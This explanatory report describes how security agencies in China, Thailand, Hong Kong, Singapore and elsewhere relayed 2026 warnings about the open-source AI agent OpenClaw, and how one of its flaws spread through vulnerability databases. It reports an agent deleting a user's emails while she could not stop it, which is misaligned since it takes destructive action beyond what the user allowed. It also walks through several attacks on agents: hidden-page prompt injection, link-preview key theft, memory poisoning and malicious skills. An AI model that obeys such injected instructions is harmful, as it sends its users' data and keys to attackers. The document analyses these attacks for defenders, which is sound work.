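# How National Security Agencies Coordinate Across Borders on Risks from Open-Source AI Software

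## Security agencies, advisories and open-source AI agents

An open-source AI agent is a program whose source code anyone may read, copy and change, and in which a language model plans tasks and carries them out on a computer by reading files, browsing the web or sending messages. A developer can put such a program online and have users on several continents within a day. The public bodies that look for security problems in software each answer to one national government, and their legal powers mostly end at that country's border.

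The best-known case is OpenClaw, an agent that the developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. Several governments warned about it in 2026, including China, whose national response team, CNCERT, published an alert in March. Such cases raise questions about how a warning from one country reaches users in another, what national rules can do about software that anyone can copy, and how the agencies cooperate.

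### The agencies and their powers

A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) collects reports of computer security problems in its country, warns the people at risk and coordinates the response. The term CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University trademark, means much the same. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025), in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a policy brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found no universally agreed definition of a national team. Typically, a government has formally designated the team, which serves as the official point of contact for teams abroad. Some teams serve everyone from ministries to the general public, while others serve only some of these groups. National teams exist in 96% of countries in Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania, so teams abroad have no obvious contact to warn in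 more than half of Oceania's countries.

Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications for their governments. Many also have a defensive role, which in some countries includes running the national response team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, is both a national response team and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC can advise users but not compel them. Its statute covers advice to the general public "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", so it may advise users abroad as freely as users at home.

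The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, can demand information from a company, order it to change its practices, fine it and prosecute offences. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the NCSC keeps this enforcement separate from the NCSC's work. The NCSC does not pass on what an organisation has told it about an incident unless the organisation consents, and it gives no opinion on whether the organisation has a legal duty to report. A company can therefore ask the NCSC for technical help without reporting itself to the regulator that might fine it.

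The United States has a civilian agency for defensive work, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separate from its signals intelligence agency, the NSA. CISA warns the public and, unlike the NCSC in its advisory role, can give orders to other parts of the government.

### Advisories, restricted notices and orders

In a public advisory, an agency describes a security problem and recommends what users should do, but nobody has to follow the advice. A restricted notice goes only to chosen recipients, for instance because the details would help attackers or embarrass a victim. A binding order requires government bodies to act, usually by a deadline.

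An agency can issue more than one kind of document for the same event. In February 2026, attackers were targeting US federal networks through flaws in Cisco SD-WAN, a system for linking an organisation's sites. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies and a public alert. CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also published a guide to finding intruders, as HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* reported. A Canadian bank could use the guide, but only the US federal civilian agencies had to follow the directive.

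CISA also issues binding operational directives, which it defines as a "compulsory direction" to federal executive departments and agencies. One of these, *BOD 26-04* (2026), requires agencies to check each flaw against four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also look for signs of a break-in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. The directive does not apply to government contractors, though agencies may write its terms into contracts.

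Two orders from the autumn of 2026 show how narrow that reach is when the software is used everywhere. In late October, CISA gave federal agencies a Thursday deadline to deal with flaws in PHP, an open-source language behind many websites, while a repair effort was under way worldwide (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The developers of Node.js, open-source software for running JavaScript on servers, released a fix for a flaw on 21 October, and CISA gave federal agencies until 10 November to address it after confirming attacks (Rojas, 2026, *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*). Server owners in other countries could install the same fixes but had no deadline from CISA.

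Security advice appears to have limited effect without an order behind it. CISA officials cite data from the telecoms company Verizon, also reported in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those under active attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. The list is public and free, so ignorance of the flaws is unlikely to be the only reason so many went unfixed.

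### How far a notice may travel

Agencies mark many notices with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. A British government body created it in 1999, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has maintained the current version since 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

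| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as the people in one meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission. The protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and teams follow it mostly because a team that leaks can expect to receive less information next time.

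FIRST counts a national team's constituents as its clients. A team that receives an AMBER notice from abroad may therefore alert a ministry or a power company that needs the information, but may not put the notice on its website. This works well when the team knows who runs the software. But no agency has a list of the people who install an agent on their laptops at home, so only a notice marked CLEAR can reach them directly.

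### How OpenClaw works

Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Its appeal, he told users, was "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." By the spring, more than 330,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest rather than installations.

At its centre is the Gateway, a single process that runs continuously on the user's machine or on a server the user rents. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes how it holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat apps, and passes messages between them and the rest of the system. Suppose the user sends a WhatsApp message asking OpenClaw to tidy a folder of holiday photos. Based on the account in Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*,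 the request goes through these steps:

1. The WhatsApp connector checks that the sender is on the list of permitted people and hands the message to the Gateway.
2. The agent runtime, the part that manages the work, assembles a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and the instructions of any installed skills.
3. The runtime sends the prompt to a language model. This may be a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, or one that runs on the user's own hardware.
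4. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a web page or change a file.
5. The runtime carries out the tool call and gives the result to the model, which may then request another.
6. When the model returns a final answer, the Gateway delivers it to WhatsApp.

The third step qualifies Steinberger's promise, because using a commercial model sends everything in the prompt from the machine to a company's servers, often in another country.

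OpenClaw needs credentials to act for its user, and it keeps them on disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists WhatsApp credentials, access tokens and logins for model providers, along with transcripts that can contain private messages. The developers advise users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may be secret. The agent remembers preferences and past work between conversations by storing them in ordinary text files in its workspace.

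Skills are add-ons that let the agent do new tasks. Many come from strangers, through a public repository called ClawHub. A skill consists largely of written instructions, and the runtime creates a weak point by trusting them much as if the user had written them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that installed harmful software without passing through OpenClaw's filter for dangerous commands. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the networking company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Most of those skills may be carelessly written rather than malicious.

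OpenClaw's developers call its default settings conservative in *Security*, which is fair for network access. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. The defaults for tools are much looser. According to *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide, tools run with the user's permissions, without requiring approval and outside any sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits the damage a program can do). Researchers also found many ordinary bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 flaw reports between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 121 concerned connections to the Gateway and 119 concerned the chat channels.

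### Prompt injection

An attacker may not need a bug. Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarise a museum's web page, and a prankster has added an instruction to that page for any AI assistant to email the reader's shopping list to the prankster. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the user cannot see it. OpenClaw fetches the page's text, including the hidden instruction, and puts it into the same prompt as the user's request.

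The model cannot reliably tell which words came from its user. If it treats the hidden line as part of the task, it returns one tool call to read the shopping list and another to send it. The runtime carries out both because the user has allowed OpenClaw to read files and send email. This is a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a page, message or document as if its user had given them. If the target were the folder of stored credentials instead of the shopping list, the same two calls would give away the user's accounts.

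The list of permitted senders offers no protection here, because the user did send the request. Better models help. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and concealed it from the user, so the rates exclude harm that the user could see. The developers also cite success rates above 80% against leading defences once a human attacker adapts to them. Users choose which model to run, and someone who runs a small one at home to save money gets an agent that is easier to fool.

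### Open-source software and open-weight models

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anyone can inspect the code that decides, for instance, which senders to trust. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the trained parameters, billions of numbers that anyone can download and run, but often withholds the training data and training code. People cannot tell how the model will behave by reading its parameters.

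CISA built its advice on this difference in *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, a guide for federal agencies published on 30 July 2026. For ordinary software, CISA considers open source "no more or less risky than other software", as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. Agencies can check the code themselves instead of relying on a vendor's word. They also have more work to do, because they need to follow newly reported flaws, install fixes, and keep track of the other components that a program depends on. A software bill of materials, which lists those components, helps them find out whether a new flaw affects them.

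*Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* summarises the guide's checklist for judging whether a project deserves trust. The checklist covers the code, the community that maintains it, how the project handles reports of flaws, and the default configuration. OpenClaw would probably do well on the size of its community but poorly on the last point, given how its tools run by default.

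CISA is stricter about AI models because an open-source licence does not oblige a developer to disclose the training data. Without that data, an agency may be unable to establish where a model came from or whether someone tampered with it. CISA therefore advises agencies to treat such a model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*. This seems right, but the guidance is for American federal agencies, and a hobbyist or a foreign ministry can download the same model without knowing the guidance exists.

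An installation of OpenClaw often combines both kinds of software, which affects who can intervene. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can block a user or change the model for everyone at once, and a government can pressure the company. If the user has downloaded an open-weight model, no outsider can do either.

Developers cannot recall an agent's code or a model's weights once people have copied them. An open-source licence gives everyone the right to keep the software, alter it and pass it on. Some copies become forks, which other people develop separately, and others are mirrors, unchanged copies on other sites. The original developers can delete their own version or publish a fix, as OpenClaw's developers did for CVE-2026-25253 on 30 January 2026, but a fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. Outdated documentation also stays online. The package-hosting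 site unpkg carries a version of OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture* from 22 January 2026 that lists a default network port the project has since dropped for one component, so anyone who sets up a firewall from that page will protect the wrong port.

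## China's March 2026 alert about OpenClaw and how it reached users abroad

CNCERT published its alert on the messaging app WeChat on the evening of Tuesday, 10 March 2026, during a Chinese craze for OpenClaw. Cloud companies were offering one-click installation of the agent. Earlier that month about a thousand people had queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed it for free, according to Xakep's *Китайский CERT предупредил об опасности OpenClaw* (2026), a Russian report on the alert. Local governments were subsidising OpenClaw even as CNCERT, another part of the Chinese state, urged caution. A technology zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in vouchers for computing power, as Liao and Chen reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026).

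China's industry ministry had issued an earlier warning on 5 February through its vulnerability database, NVDB. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the concern was that an agent that runs continuously and makes its own decisions could be manipulated through prompts or taken over by attackers if its owner had not set up proper controls.

### The text of the alert

The Chinese text is available in HK01's *OpenClaw被指藏多個安全風險 官方發布「國家級風險提示」*, a reprint by a Hong Kong news site. CNCERT started from the agent's wide permissions and very weak default settings, which together mean that an attacker who finds a way in can easily take full control. CNCERT added that careless installation and use had already led to serious risks, of which it listed four:

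1. **Prompt injection.** Hidden instructions in a web page can lead OpenClaw to give away the user's system keys.
2. **Mistaken deletion.** OpenClaw misunderstands what the user wants and wipes out emails or important production data. This takes no attacker at all.
3. **Malicious skills.** Several skills can steal keys or install a backdoor, which turns the computer into a "broiler", Chinese slang for a machine that somebody else controls.
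4. **Known flaws.** Researchers had already published several flaws of medium and high severity, through which attackers could take over the system and steal data.

An individual could lose photos, chat histories, payment accounts and API keys, which are passwords that programs use to log in to online services. A bank or an energy company could lose trade secrets and source code, or its whole business system could stop working.

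CNCERT's advice came in four groups. On the network side, it told users to keep OpenClaw's management port, the numbered entry point through which the Gateway takes instructions, off the public internet, to require authentication, and to run the agent in a container, a common kind of sandbox. The port matters more than OpenClaw's current defaults suggest, because older versions of the Gateway accepted connections from any machine, and more than 340,000 installations worldwide were open to the internet, according to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice to its staff and students. Liao and Chen passed on a developer's story of a similar mistake. A friend using OpenClaw to write code left a browser reachable from the internet through a remote desktop, and a few days later fraudulent payments nearly used up the friend's credit card limit.

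In the second group, on credentials and records, CNCERT advised users not to store keys as plain text in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program, and to keep and audit a complete log of what the agent does. In the third, on skills and other plugins, it advised them to turn off automatic updates and to install only extensions from trusted channels with a verified signature, a cryptographic check that nobody has altered the file since its author signed it. Finally, it advised users to follow OpenClaw's security updates and install them promptly.

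The instructions to turn off automatic updates and to update promptly are consistent if the first refers to plugins, though they sound contradictory. The author of a harmless skill, or someone who stole that author's password, could release a harmful new version. The Chinese phrase does not specify which updates it means, and only its place among the plugin measures indicates that it means plugin updates.

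Two foreign reports misstated CNCERT's advice to turn off automatic updates for plugins or left its scope unclear. The News International's *China's cyber agency raises concerns over OpenClaw AI*, published in Pakistan on 12 March, told readers that the OpenClaw system itself should not update automatically. Xakep told Russian readers the next day to turn off automatic updates, without limiting this to plugins. Neither mentioned the advice to install patches. Someone who followed either version could have ended up with an old copy of OpenClaw with all the published flaws that CNCERT was worried about.

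CNCERT's alert did not name any malicious skills, specific flaws or safe version numbers. Even with an accurate translation, users could learn only that OpenClaw was risky in general, not whether their own copy needed fixing immediately.

### Six days to Thailand

Translation delayed the alert by a few hours at most. The state newspaper China Daily had an English report online at 19:58 the same evening. In *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, Jiang (2026) covered prompt injection and the known flaws but left out mistaken deletion and malicious skills. The next day, the China News Service published *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software*, in which Zhang (2026) described all four risks but none of the recommended measures. TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, listed most of the measures in a single sentence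 the same day.

The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog published the most complete English version of the alert on 13 March. *China's Cyber Centre Warns of OpenClaw Risks Amidst National Surge* (2026) linked to the WeChat post and included all four risks and nearly all the advice, including the log audits. A response team abroad could have read the substance of the alert in English by then.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's response team, used a different article about the alert, from the widely read cybersecurity site The Hacker News. Claw Times, a small site about OpenClaw, dates that article to Saturday 14 March. ThaiCERT published its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) on Monday 16 March, the first working day after the article appeared, and linked to the article as its only source. The Thai notice came six days after the Chinese alert, and four of those days passed before The Hacker News covered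 the alert.

CNCERT may also have contacted ThaiCERT directly, since national teams exchange messages through membership networks and seldom publish them. The Thai notice shows no sign of such contact. Like the article in The Hacker News, it omits CNCERT's advice on log audits and signed plugins.

The numbering of ThaiCERT's notices suggests that it relied on a news site because it publishes so many. The notice of 25 February is number 112 of the year and the one of 16 March is number 148, which makes 36 notices in 19 days. A team that publishes almost two a day will often summarise what others have written, and ThaiCERT had already done so with OpenClaw in February. Distrust of China probably had little to do with it, because ThaiCERT opened the March notice by naming CNCERT, which it would hardly have done if it thought the name would put readers off.

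The date of the alert became unclear as news of it spread. ThaiCERT called it urgent but did not mention that it was six days old. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures, dates it to 12 March. *Your AI Agent Might Be Leaking Your Data. Here's the OpenClaw Story* (2026), by the security company Secure.com, dates it to 14 March, the day of the Hacker News article. Even an error of a few days can matter, because administrators use such dates to work out how long attackers have known about a problem.

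### What changed between the three texts

The table follows each point of CNCERT's alert through the two later texts.

| Point | CNCERT, 10 March | The Hacker News, 14 March | ThaiCERT, 16 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak default settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Through web pages | Through web pages; adds an attack that uses link previews and credits PromptArmor | Through web pages and documents; includes the link-preview attack without credit |
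| Mistaken deletion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malicious skills | Yes | Yes | A passing mention of dangerous add-ons |
| Known flaws in OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | No |
| Danger to finance and energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the management port off the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require authentication | Yes | No | No |
| Run OpenClaw in a container | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not store keys in plain text | Yes | Yes | No |
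| Audit the logs | Yes | No | No |
| Install add-ons only from trusted sources | Yes, with verified signatures | Yes | Yes |
| Turn off automatic updates | Yes, among the plugin measures | Yes, for skills | Yes, for extensions |
| Update OpenClaw itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The largest addition is the research by PromptArmor, an AI security company. In February its researchers had found a way to steal data through link previews, the small summaries that chat apps show under a web address. Suppose a user asks OpenClaw over Telegram to summarise a recipe, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the recipe page. The theft then goes as follows:

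1. The hidden text tells the agent to include a link to the attacker's website in its answer, with the user's API key written into the address.
2. OpenClaw sends the answer, link included, to the chat.
3. The chat app requests the address in order to build the preview.
4. The attacker's server receives the request and, with it, the key.

Unlike an ordinary phishing attack, this one doesn't require the user to click anything, so the user doesn't get a chance to be suspicious of a link.

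The Hacker News credited the link-preview attack to PromptArmor, but described it between CNCERT's first risk and the other three. ThaiCERT's condensed version introduced CNCERT's alert and then described the attack as the "most concerning attack method identified", without mentioning PromptArmor. A Thai reader would naturally conclude that CNCERT had discovered it.

The Hacker News and ThaiCERT also failed to credit CNCERT for its own advice. The Hacker News wrote that users "are advised" to take the measures, without saying by whom, and ThaiCERT attributed them to "security experts". ThaiCERT's notice therefore made a private company's finding seem to come from the Chinese government, without telling readers that the advice actually did. A careful reader can sort this out in a minute or two by following the link to the article, but anyone who reads only the notice has no reason to check.

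Because of the mix-up, the notice's advice also does not fit its main threat. Closing the management port does not stop link previews from leaking data, because the data leaves through the chat app. Running the agent in a container helps somewhat by limiting which secrets it can read. Turning off link previews would stop the attack at its third step, but ThaiCERT did not suggest it.

ThaiCERT's most serious omission was the advice to update OpenClaw. Users can take most of the other precautions and still be running a version with a published flaw, which attackers can read about as easily as defenders can. The Hacker News had included the advice at the end of a long sentence. ThaiCERT left it out but kept the instruction just before it, to turn off automatic updates for add-ons, and explained that attackers could slip in malicious code through a compromised update.

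Other versions of the alert lost less detail. The Shanghai university repeated three of CNCERT's four risks in the same order, often in the same words, and added others, such as strangers who charge to install OpenClaw and may leave malware behind. Writing in the same language as CNCERT made this easier, but ForkLog included all four risks in its English version. ThaiCERT was working from a summary that also covered several other stories, and had to guess which parts mattered.

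A different kind of distortion appears in *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary reports that OpenClaw had already led to data leaks, takeovers and fraud, whereas CNCERT had warned of serious risks and gave no count of victims. The monitor may have drawn on other news for the incidents, so the difference does not prove an error, but a foreign official who read only the summary would find it more alarming than CNCERT's alert.

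### Other official warnings

ThaiCERT had warned about OpenClaw almost two weeks before CNCERT's alert. Its notice of 25 February, *OpenClaw* (2026), also relayed another source, a blog post by the antivirus company Malwarebytes. The notice reported that the security firm Hudson Rock had found malware that steals OpenClaw's stored keys, that the agent had deleted many emails belonging to a Meta employee who could not stop it, and that the Dutch data protection authority had warned organisations not to use such agents on systems with sensitive data. The advice, credited to Microsoft, was better than in March and included giving the agent as few permissions as possible, watching its logs, and planning how to reset the system and replace the keys. This notice did not tell users to update OpenClaw either.

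WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian state government's security operations centre, advises administrators to apply the developers' fixes. Its number dates it to 9 March, a day before CNCERT's alert. The notice is only a few lines long and lists six CVE identifiers, which databases worldwide use to refer to the same flaws. It gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as at risk. It has little on prompt injection or bad skills, but administrators can use it to check within seconds whether their version is at risk, which CNCERT's alert did not allow.

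Hong Kong's response team, HKCERT, issued its warning on 12 March, two days after CNCERT. HKCERT (2026) cited OpenClaw's documentation and unnamed "reports", and did not mention CNCERT. The timing suggests that the Chinese alert may have prompted the warning, but the content differs enough to show that HKCERT did its own reading. HKCERT warned about fake copies of OpenClaw on GitHub that install malware, some of which Bing's AI search had recommended. It also told users to update as soon as possible because malicious websites could take over an agent through a flaw that the developers had patched on 26 February. HKCERT is in a Chinese city and its staff can read Chinese, so its omission of CNCERT is further evidence that a missing citation need not reflect political distrust.

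Singapore took longest and produced by far the most detailed advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body that both regulates and promotes the technology industry, published its *Case Study* (2026) on 14 May. The *Case Study* drew on the experience of two government agencies and of companies that had tried OpenClaw, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) turned it into the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). Some Chinese experience therefore reached Singapore through Tencent, which was promoting OpenClaw, rather than through CNCERT.

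IMDA described memory poisoning, a risk that CNCERT's alert did not mention. An attacker can plant two instructions at different times, each of which looks harmless on its own. One might tell the agent to gather all the relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and the other might tell it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. OpenClaw stores both in its memory. Weeks later, the user asks for a financial report, and the agent sends the company's data to the attacker. Restarting the agent does not erase the instructions, so CSA advised organisations to rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy.

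The study also qualifies the most common advice in these warnings, cautioning that a container alone may not be enough because it shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine and a program can sometimes break out of it. IMDA preferred a separate device or cloud server. It also recommended testing the safeguards by trying to make them fail. For instance, if the owner asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, the agent should show what it would delete and wait for approval. That test addresses mistaken deletion, a risk for which CNCERT had offered no specific remedy beyond isolation.

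CSA gave individuals and organisations separate lists of precautions. It advised individuals to keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data, run it from an account without administrator rights and install updates promptly. It advised organisations to also send the agent's outgoing traffic through a controlled proxy and give the agent its own short-lived credentials. Separate lists are more realistic than one list for everybody, since few hobbyists will audit logs.

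Even this domestic work relied on foreign reporting. IMDA took its count of known flaws, over 400 by late April, from the vulnerability platform OpenCVE, and its example of malware in fake skills from an article in The Hacker News. ThaiCERT also relied partly on The Hacker News, so an error there could have appeared in both countries. IMDA was less exposed because it could compare the reporting with what its partners had found in practice.

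| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Basis of the warning | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB, China, as reported by CGTN | The ministry's own notice | Control access, audit and harden the system |
| 25 February | ThaiCERT, Thailand | Malwarebytes blog post | Isolate the agent, limit its permissions, check skills, watch logs |
| 9 March | WASOC, Western Australia (state) | Published CVE identifiers | Apply the developers' fixes |
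| 10 March | CNCERT, China, as reprinted by HK01 | Its own alert; no source named | Close the port, isolate the agent, protect keys, control plugins, install patches |
| 12 March | HKCERT, Hong Kong | OpenClaw's documentation and unnamed reports | Check download sources, update at once, distrust skills |
| 16 March | ThaiCERT, Thailand | Article in The Hacker News | Close the port, use a container, get add-ons from trusted sources |
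| 28 May | CSA, Singapore | IMDA case study | Keep sensitive data away, require human approval, update promptly |

The table omits some national warnings. The Dutch authority's is missing because ThaiCERT gave neither its date nor its full advice. CNCERT followed up on 22 March with longer guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, as Cui reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). India's response team issued a high-severity advisory on 26 April, but according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), it concerned advanced AI models' ability to find flaws and carry out attacks, which is a different problem from an agent that its owner has set up badly.

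South Korean companies restricted OpenClaw early. By 8 February Naver and Kakao, two of the country's largest internet companies, had told staff not to use it on their internal networks, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 맘대로 PC 조작… 네이버 등 '오픈클로' 금지령* (2026). A day later 이 reported in *나 대신 PC 조작하는 AI '오픈클로'…IT업계 사용금지령* that the marketplace app Karrot had done the same, and mentioned the Chinese industry ministry's warning of 5 February, which had reached Korea through the foreign press in four days. On 15 September the Korea Internet & Security Agency announced that it was working on a security guide for autonomous agents, as 김 reported in *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* (2026). An employer can enforce a ban on its own network the same day, which no agency in the table could do for the public. But the ban doesn't cover employees who run OpenClaw at home, so they depend on public warnings.

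It is much harder to find out how many people acted on any of these warnings. A counter on ThaiCERT's website shows 392 views for the March notice and 2,292 for the February one. Those figures leave out people who read the advice elsewhere and include people who changed nothing. A fall in the number of exposed installations would be better evidence, but an internet scan cannot show whether an owner closed a port because of advice from CNCERT, ThaiCERT or a friend, or lost interest in the agent and switched it off.

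## One OpenClaw flaw in the vulnerability databases of several countries

CNCERT's alert lost detail as it spread abroad because each writer chose what to keep. Warnings about specific software flaws also spread through databases that automatically copy records from one another, and programs on users' machines compare those records with the installed software. Automatic copying preserves version numbers more reliably, along with any mistakes in the records.

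In early 2026, the vulnerability databases of several countries listed an obscure OpenClaw flaw. It was in an optional plugin that connects the agent to Nextcloud Talk, the chat app of an open-source system for storing and sharing files. The plugin's owner can limit who gives the agent orders by listing permitted user IDs. Talk sends each message with the sender's fixed user ID and a display name that the sender can change, and the plugin accepted the message if either one matched the list. If the owner had permitted only the ID "anna", a colleague could have changed their display name to "anna" and given the agent orders.

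### From the project to the user's machine

The flaw is now CVE-2026-28474. Based on the dates in NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026), the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's record, and in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw Nextcloud Talk < 2026.2.6* (2026), the official CVE record, news of it spread as follows:

1. OpenClaw's developers introduced the mistake on 20 January 2026. They corrected the code on 4 February and released a fixed plugin, version 2026.2.6, on 7 February.
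2. Their advisory entered GitHub's public database on 17 February, under a number beginning with GHSA.
3. VulnCheck, an American security company, reserved a CVE identifier on 27 February and published the record on 5 March at 21:59 UTC.
4. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, copied the record within minutes. NIST's staff can later add their own severity score and a standard product name.
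5. The Dutch centre's record opened at 22:28, 29 minutes after VulnCheck's. Spain and Croatia also have entries.
6. Scanners, which compare the software on a machine with such databases, could then report the flaw to anyone who had the plugin.

Only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign a CVE identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE programme, and the authorities include software makers, security companies such as VulnCheck and some national response teams. The CVE record appeared 16 days after the GitHub advisory, and the databases then took half an hour to copy it. A security executive quoted in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) says some flaws get an identifier almost immediately, while others take weeks or months.

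Many OpenClaw flaws had no CVE identifier. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck asked the CVE programme to let it work through 170 of them at once. One OpenClaw maintainer had told the company that GitHub's numbers were "fine at this stage, thanks". MITRE objected because its procedure covers individual flaws rather than all the flaws in a project. Most company scanners look for CVE identifiers and may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub number. GitHub's staff had reviewed only about 8% of the more than 288,000 advisories in its own database, according to a Brazilian-led study that Gooding cites. Projects that depend on a faulty package get no automatic alert until someone has reviewed the advisory.

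### What the Dutch record contains

The Dutch centre publishes its records in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard file format that sets where each fact goes so that software can read advisories from any publisher. A CSAF file starts with the publisher, the history of changes and a sharing label, here TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR. A "product tree" then lists the affected software by name and version. The rest describes the flaw, scores it and links it to products in the tree. A company can have a program download these files every night and check them against a list of the software it uses.

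Over about 16 hours, NCSC-NL's software assembled the record from five sources: NVD, the CVE programme's list, OSV (a database of open-source flaws that includes GitHub's advisories), Germany's response team CERT-Bund, and FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. The centre warns users that it cannot guarantee the result. CSAF lets a program find the affected versions in the file, but whether those versions are correct depends on the sources.

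### Why the scores differ

| Number | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 out of 10 | VulnCheck, with version 4.0 of CVSS | How easy an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| 9.8 out of 10 | VulnCheck, with version 3.1 of CVSS | The same, with an older formula |
| 4.9 | NCSC-NL | The centre's own assessment, which also considers how common the product is |
| 0.052% | FIRST | The chance that someone will observe attacks on the flaw within 30 days |

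An analyst calculates a CVSS score by answering a fixed set of questions. VulnCheck answered that an attacker could use the flaw over the internet, without special conditions, an account or any action by the victim, and could seriously damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The questions don't cover how many people have the plugin or whether anyone wants to attack it, so a flaw can score 9.3 and still have only about a 1 in 1,900 chance that attacks using it will be observed in the next month.

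Some of VulnCheck's answers are debatable. An attacker would normally need an account on the Nextcloud server to change a display name. The GitHub advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), gives a score of 9.3 even though it lists no effect on availability. OpenClaw's connections to Telegram and Matrix had very similar flaws, in which the program also trusted names that users could change. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), which the security engineer Jerry Gamblin built with OpenClaw, lists their scores as 6.9 and 6.3. A difference of up to three points between such similar flaws suggests that the scores are not reliable to the decimal place.

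The Dutch score was low mainly because few people use the product and NVD had data on the type of weakness. A CVSS score from a private source and product data from CERT-Bund raised it. It seems odd for a flaw's urgency to depend on whether a particular database has an entry on it. Perhaps NCSC-NL derived the formula from statistics on past flaws, but the record does not include the formula. The 4.9 is still more useful to an administrator sorting through hundreds of new flaws, since hardly anyone has this plugin. Anyone who does have it should update, even if the average user's risk is low.

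CISA added its own assessment to the CVE record on 9 March. It reported no known attacks, but judged that an attack could be automated and, if successful, would give the attacker total control. The flaw therefore met two of CISA's four criteria for urgent repair. Whether it meets a third, exposure to the internet, depends on the installation.

### How the wrong product got into the records

OpenClaw's developers said in their advisory that the main program was unaffected unless the user had installed the plugin. The Dutch record nevertheless lists OpenClaw itself as vulnerable in every version before 2026.2.14, a range that came from CERT-Bund.

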